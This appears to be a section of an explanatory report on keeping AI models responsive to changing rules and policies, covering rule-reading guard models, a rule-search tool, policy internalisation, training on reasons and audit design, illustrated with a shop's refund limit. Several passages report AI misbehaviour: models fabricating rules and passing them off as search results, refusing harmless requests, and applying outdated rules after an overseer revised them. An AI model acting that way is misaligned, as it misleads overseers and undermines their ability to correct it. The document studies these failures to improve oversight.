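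Part of the difficulty is handling many rules at once. When Zhang and colleagues gave gpt-oss-safeguard-120B one rule at a time, with the relevant context already sorted, its exact matches rose from 2.0% to 42.3% at the second level and from 0.2% to 8.0% at the third. GPT-5.5 improved at the second level but not at the third. However, failures on the invented framework are not evidence of habit, because a model has no old verdict about a rule written in invented terms.

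Reading rules also takes time. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, the 20-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss-safeguard took an average of 13.3 seconds per case, and the larger BabelGuard model took 1.5 seconds. A smaller BabelGuard, which reads no rules and answers only "safe" or "unsafe", took 0.055 seconds. If a shop ran 10,000 claims one after another at those speeds, gpt-oss-safeguard would take about 37 hours, the larger BabelGuard about four hours, and the smaller one about nine minutes.

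### Rules the model looks up

A model could save time by consulting the rules only when it needs them. In *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 107 safety rules in a separate document and gave models a tool for searching it, which the models could choose whether to use for each request. With no safety measures, an 8-billion-parameter model responded safely to 68.9% of harmful requests and refused 5.1% of harmless ones. With the tool but no extra training, it refused 22.7% of harmless requests. After training, it responded safely to 99.0% of harmful requests and refused 4.3% of harmless ones.

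An engineer can edit such a document in a minute, and the next search will return the new rule, but this helps only if the model recognises that it needs to search. A refund model that is confident the limit is £100 has no reason to check, like the agent in Keramati's theory that never consults its corrected planner. The scores above measure refusals, so they don't show whether the model would follow an edited document.

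During training, models sometimes made up rules and presented them as search results, so the researchers gave such answers no reward. A made-up rule would be especially harmful after a revision, because the model would probably base it on what it learned earlier.

The second problem was that the models came to prefer searching. Training compares several attempts at the same question. Suppose six of eight attempts use the search tool, two don't, and both kinds earn about the same reward. Ordinary training then strengthens searching because it is more common, much as Miller's value-free habits grow with repetition. To correct this, Wang and colleagues gave each attempt a weight that falls as its kind becomes more common. In the simplest version, each of the six attempts counts for two thirds and each of the other two counts double, so the two groups have equal influence. A shop whose rules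 change often might prefer to keep the bias, since an unnecessary search does less harm than an outdated verdict.

### Rules trained into the weights

A commercial chatbot's instructions may run from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, while a typical question has 50 to 200. Training the rules into the model's weights removes most of the text it has to read. An early example is deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in December 2024. It trains the model on generated reasoning that draws on written safety rules, so that the model can later reason from rules it has learned. Critics, including the researchers behind the search tool, argue that this ties remembered rules too rigidly to refusal.

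A model can also write the rules itself. In Wang, Zhu and colleagues' *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* (2025), a model sees a small set of harmful and harmless requests, drafts a guideline for telling them apart, and revises it up to four times based on its own errors. The score is the average of the share of harmful requests a model handled safely and the share of harmless ones it did not refuse. On one set of requests, an 8-billion-parameter model gained 23.4 points with the guideline in its prompt. After training on answers that followed the guideline, it gained 14.1 points without it in the prompt. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the gains were 20.0 and 13.3 points.

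So about a third or more of the benefit disappeared when the guideline moved into the weights. The first stage of training used only 200 requests of each kind, so repeating it after revising the guideline would take little data. But these gains all come from the guideline the model had trained on, so they don't show what it would do if a revised guideline in its prompt contradicted the trained one.

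Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran that kind of test in *Multimodal Policy Internalization for Conversational Agents*. Their models learned policies that work like decision trees, with up to six layers of conditions about what a picture shows, and a separate policy about which software tools to use. After training, the models answered without the policy in the prompt, which cut prompt length by up to 93.9% and prompt processing time by up to 85.7%. The researchers then changed the conditions, put the new ones in the prompt and measured accuracy again. One model's accuracy fell from 77.8% under the old text policy to 59.4% under the new one.

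Another experiment in the same paper makes it less clear that the old policy's influence on the model explains the difference. In this experiment, the researchers put the unchanged policy back into the prompt. They ran three of their trained models on all three tests, and the table shows the best one's accuracy in percent.

| What the prompt contained | Text policy | Policy with example pictures | Tool policy |
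|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 65.9 | 84.7 | 81.1 |
| The policy it had trained on | 35.2 | 69.9 | 66.8 |
| A changed policy | 48.7 | 82.7 | 63.0 |

Restoring the old text policy reduced accuracy even more than replacing it did. The model had learned to answer without reading a policy, and the extra text may have confused it. Accuracy also doesn't distinguish stale answers from other errors. To measure habit, the researchers would have to count how many wrong answers were right under the old policy.

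How well a model coped with a changed policy depended heavily on its training. One model learned from worked reasoning and then by trial and error, without reading the policy in either stage. Its accuracy on the policy with pictures fell from 74.4% to 37.6% after the change. A model trained with the researchers' full method scored 85.0% before the change and 85.2% after. The full method adds an initial stage of training on the policy text and lets the model read the policy during half of its trial-and-error attempts. Perhaps practice in reading one policy helped the model follow a new one, but the comparison doesn't show which addition mattered.

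Wang and colleagues also report that models trained with the policy in the prompt performed near chance once it was removed. They count this as a failure because they wanted the models to work without having to read the policy each time. For an overseer who expects to change her mind, the result is partly good news, because it means the models depended on text she can edit.

### Training on reasons

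A model might adjust better if it had learned why a rule exists. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude explains the reasons for much of the behaviour the company wants and relies more on judgement than on fixed rules. The cheese experiment gives this approach some support, because the reason a model had read shaped how it generalised, but it did not test what happens when that reason is later withdrawn.

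Wang and colleagues' policy experiments partly test whether training on worked reasoning, rather than on answers alone, helps a model adapt when a policy changes. When the text policy changed, accuracy fell from 15.2% to 5.4% in the model trained on answers, but only from 17.8% to 16.4% in the model trained on reasoning. When the tool policy changed, the model trained on reasoning lost more, falling from 54.5% to 38.7%, while the other fell from 40.8% to 37.0%. The evidence is mixed, and neither model had learned the text policy well even before it changed.

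The reasoning in this experiment also covered only the steps for applying the policy, such as checking a shape and moving to the next condition, and not the policy's purpose. A model that learned the purpose might adjust before anybody changed the rule, which could be a drawback. If the manager lowered the refund limit because cash was short, a model that detected a good month's sales might start approving £75 claims before she intended.

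### Varied practice and more time to respond

Rats that worked for two different foods stayed sensitive to devaluation, which suggests that engineers could vary the rule during a model's training. People with longer to prepare gave fewer old responses, which suggests that engineers could also let the model reason for longer before it answers.

The DynaGuard comparison is the best evidence for varying the rule during training. The 42-point gain is large, but it comes from one small model, and the test covered new rules without reversing any old ones. The Go program KataGo was trained on the same principle, using many komi values.

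The evidence that more time to reason helps is less consistent. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-5.5 at low reasoning effort and at its highest setting, using a score that tolerates a few errors per case. Extra effort added little on independent rules, 5.5 points on rules with exceptions and conditions, and 14.5 points on the invented framework. But in Hoover and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on varied policies with reasoning scored 75.4 on unseen rules, and one trained on the verdicts alone scored 75.9. On ordinary safety judgements, which neither model had practised, the model trained with reasoning scored 68.0 and the other scored 53.2.

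Reasoning seems to help when the kind of rule is unfamiliar, but after varied practice a quick answer can be just as good. More reasoning time is not a reliable fix by itself, because on the altered puzzles it often led the models back to the familiar solution. Varying the rule during practice also adds no time when the model is in use, while longer reasoning slows every answer.

### What to distil, when to retrain and what to audit

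The safest parts of a judgement to distil are those that don't depend on the goal. A fast model could read the amount, the date and the reason from a refund claim, and a line of ordinary code could compare the amount with the limit. The manager could then change the limit by editing one number, and the new limit would apply from the next claim. For transit designs, a model could estimate costs and travel times for each district while the overseer's weights for them are kept in a separate table.

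Many judgements can't be reduced to a formula, such as whether a reply to an angry customer is polite enough. For these, engineers can put the rule in the model's input, vary it during training, and record in every example the rule that applied. The example "claim £75, approve" becomes wrong when the limit falls to £50, but "limit £100, claim £75, approve" remains correct. In later training, engineers can therefore reuse old examples that include their rule without teaching the model to apply the old limit.

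If the model doesn't follow a new rule from its input, the shop can send the affected claims to a slower reviewer until engineers retrain it. Retraining pays for itself after

K / (N × f × s) days

where K is the cost of retraining, N is the number of cases a day, f is the share on which the old and new rules disagree, and s is the extra cost of a slow review. Suppose the shop handles 1,000 claims a day, a quarter of them fall between £50 and £100, a slow review costs an extra 20p, and retraining costs £400. The reviews cost £50 a day, so retraining pays for itself after eight days. If only 2% of claims fall in that range, it takes 100 days. A manager who changes the limit every week should keep the slow reviewer or rebuild the model so that it reads the limit.

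Retraining on a fixed schedule doesn't account for these differences. If the shop retrains once a month, the model isn't trained on a new rule until about two weeks after the change, on average, however many claims the rule affects. It would be better to audit the model whenever the rule changes and retrain it if it fails.

The audit should concentrate on cases where the old and new rules disagree, because a model that ignores the change still gets all the others right. Suppose the rules disagree on 2% of claims and the model gives the old answer to a tenth of those. An auditor who picks claims at random needs to check about 1,500 for a 95% chance of finding at least one outdated answer, but only 29 if she picks from the claims where the rules disagree.

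When the rule is a number, cases where the old and new instructions lead to different verdicts are easy to find. For judgements such as politeness, the slow overseer can judge a batch of recent cases under both the old and new instructions and keep those where the verdicts differ. She should also check some cases where the verdicts agree, in case retraining has changed answers that ought to stay the same.

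Existing benchmarks suggest other cases for the audit. The DynaGuard test set has policies that allow what a safety model would usually flag, such as anatomical terms in a medical setting, and policies that forbid what it would usually allow. In *SafePyramid*, models often applied an exception because one phrase resembled its condition, although the rest of the conversation showed that the exception didn't apply. If the manager adds an exception for unsafe products, the audit should therefore include a £75 claim from a customer who complains that the courier left his parcel in an unsafe place.
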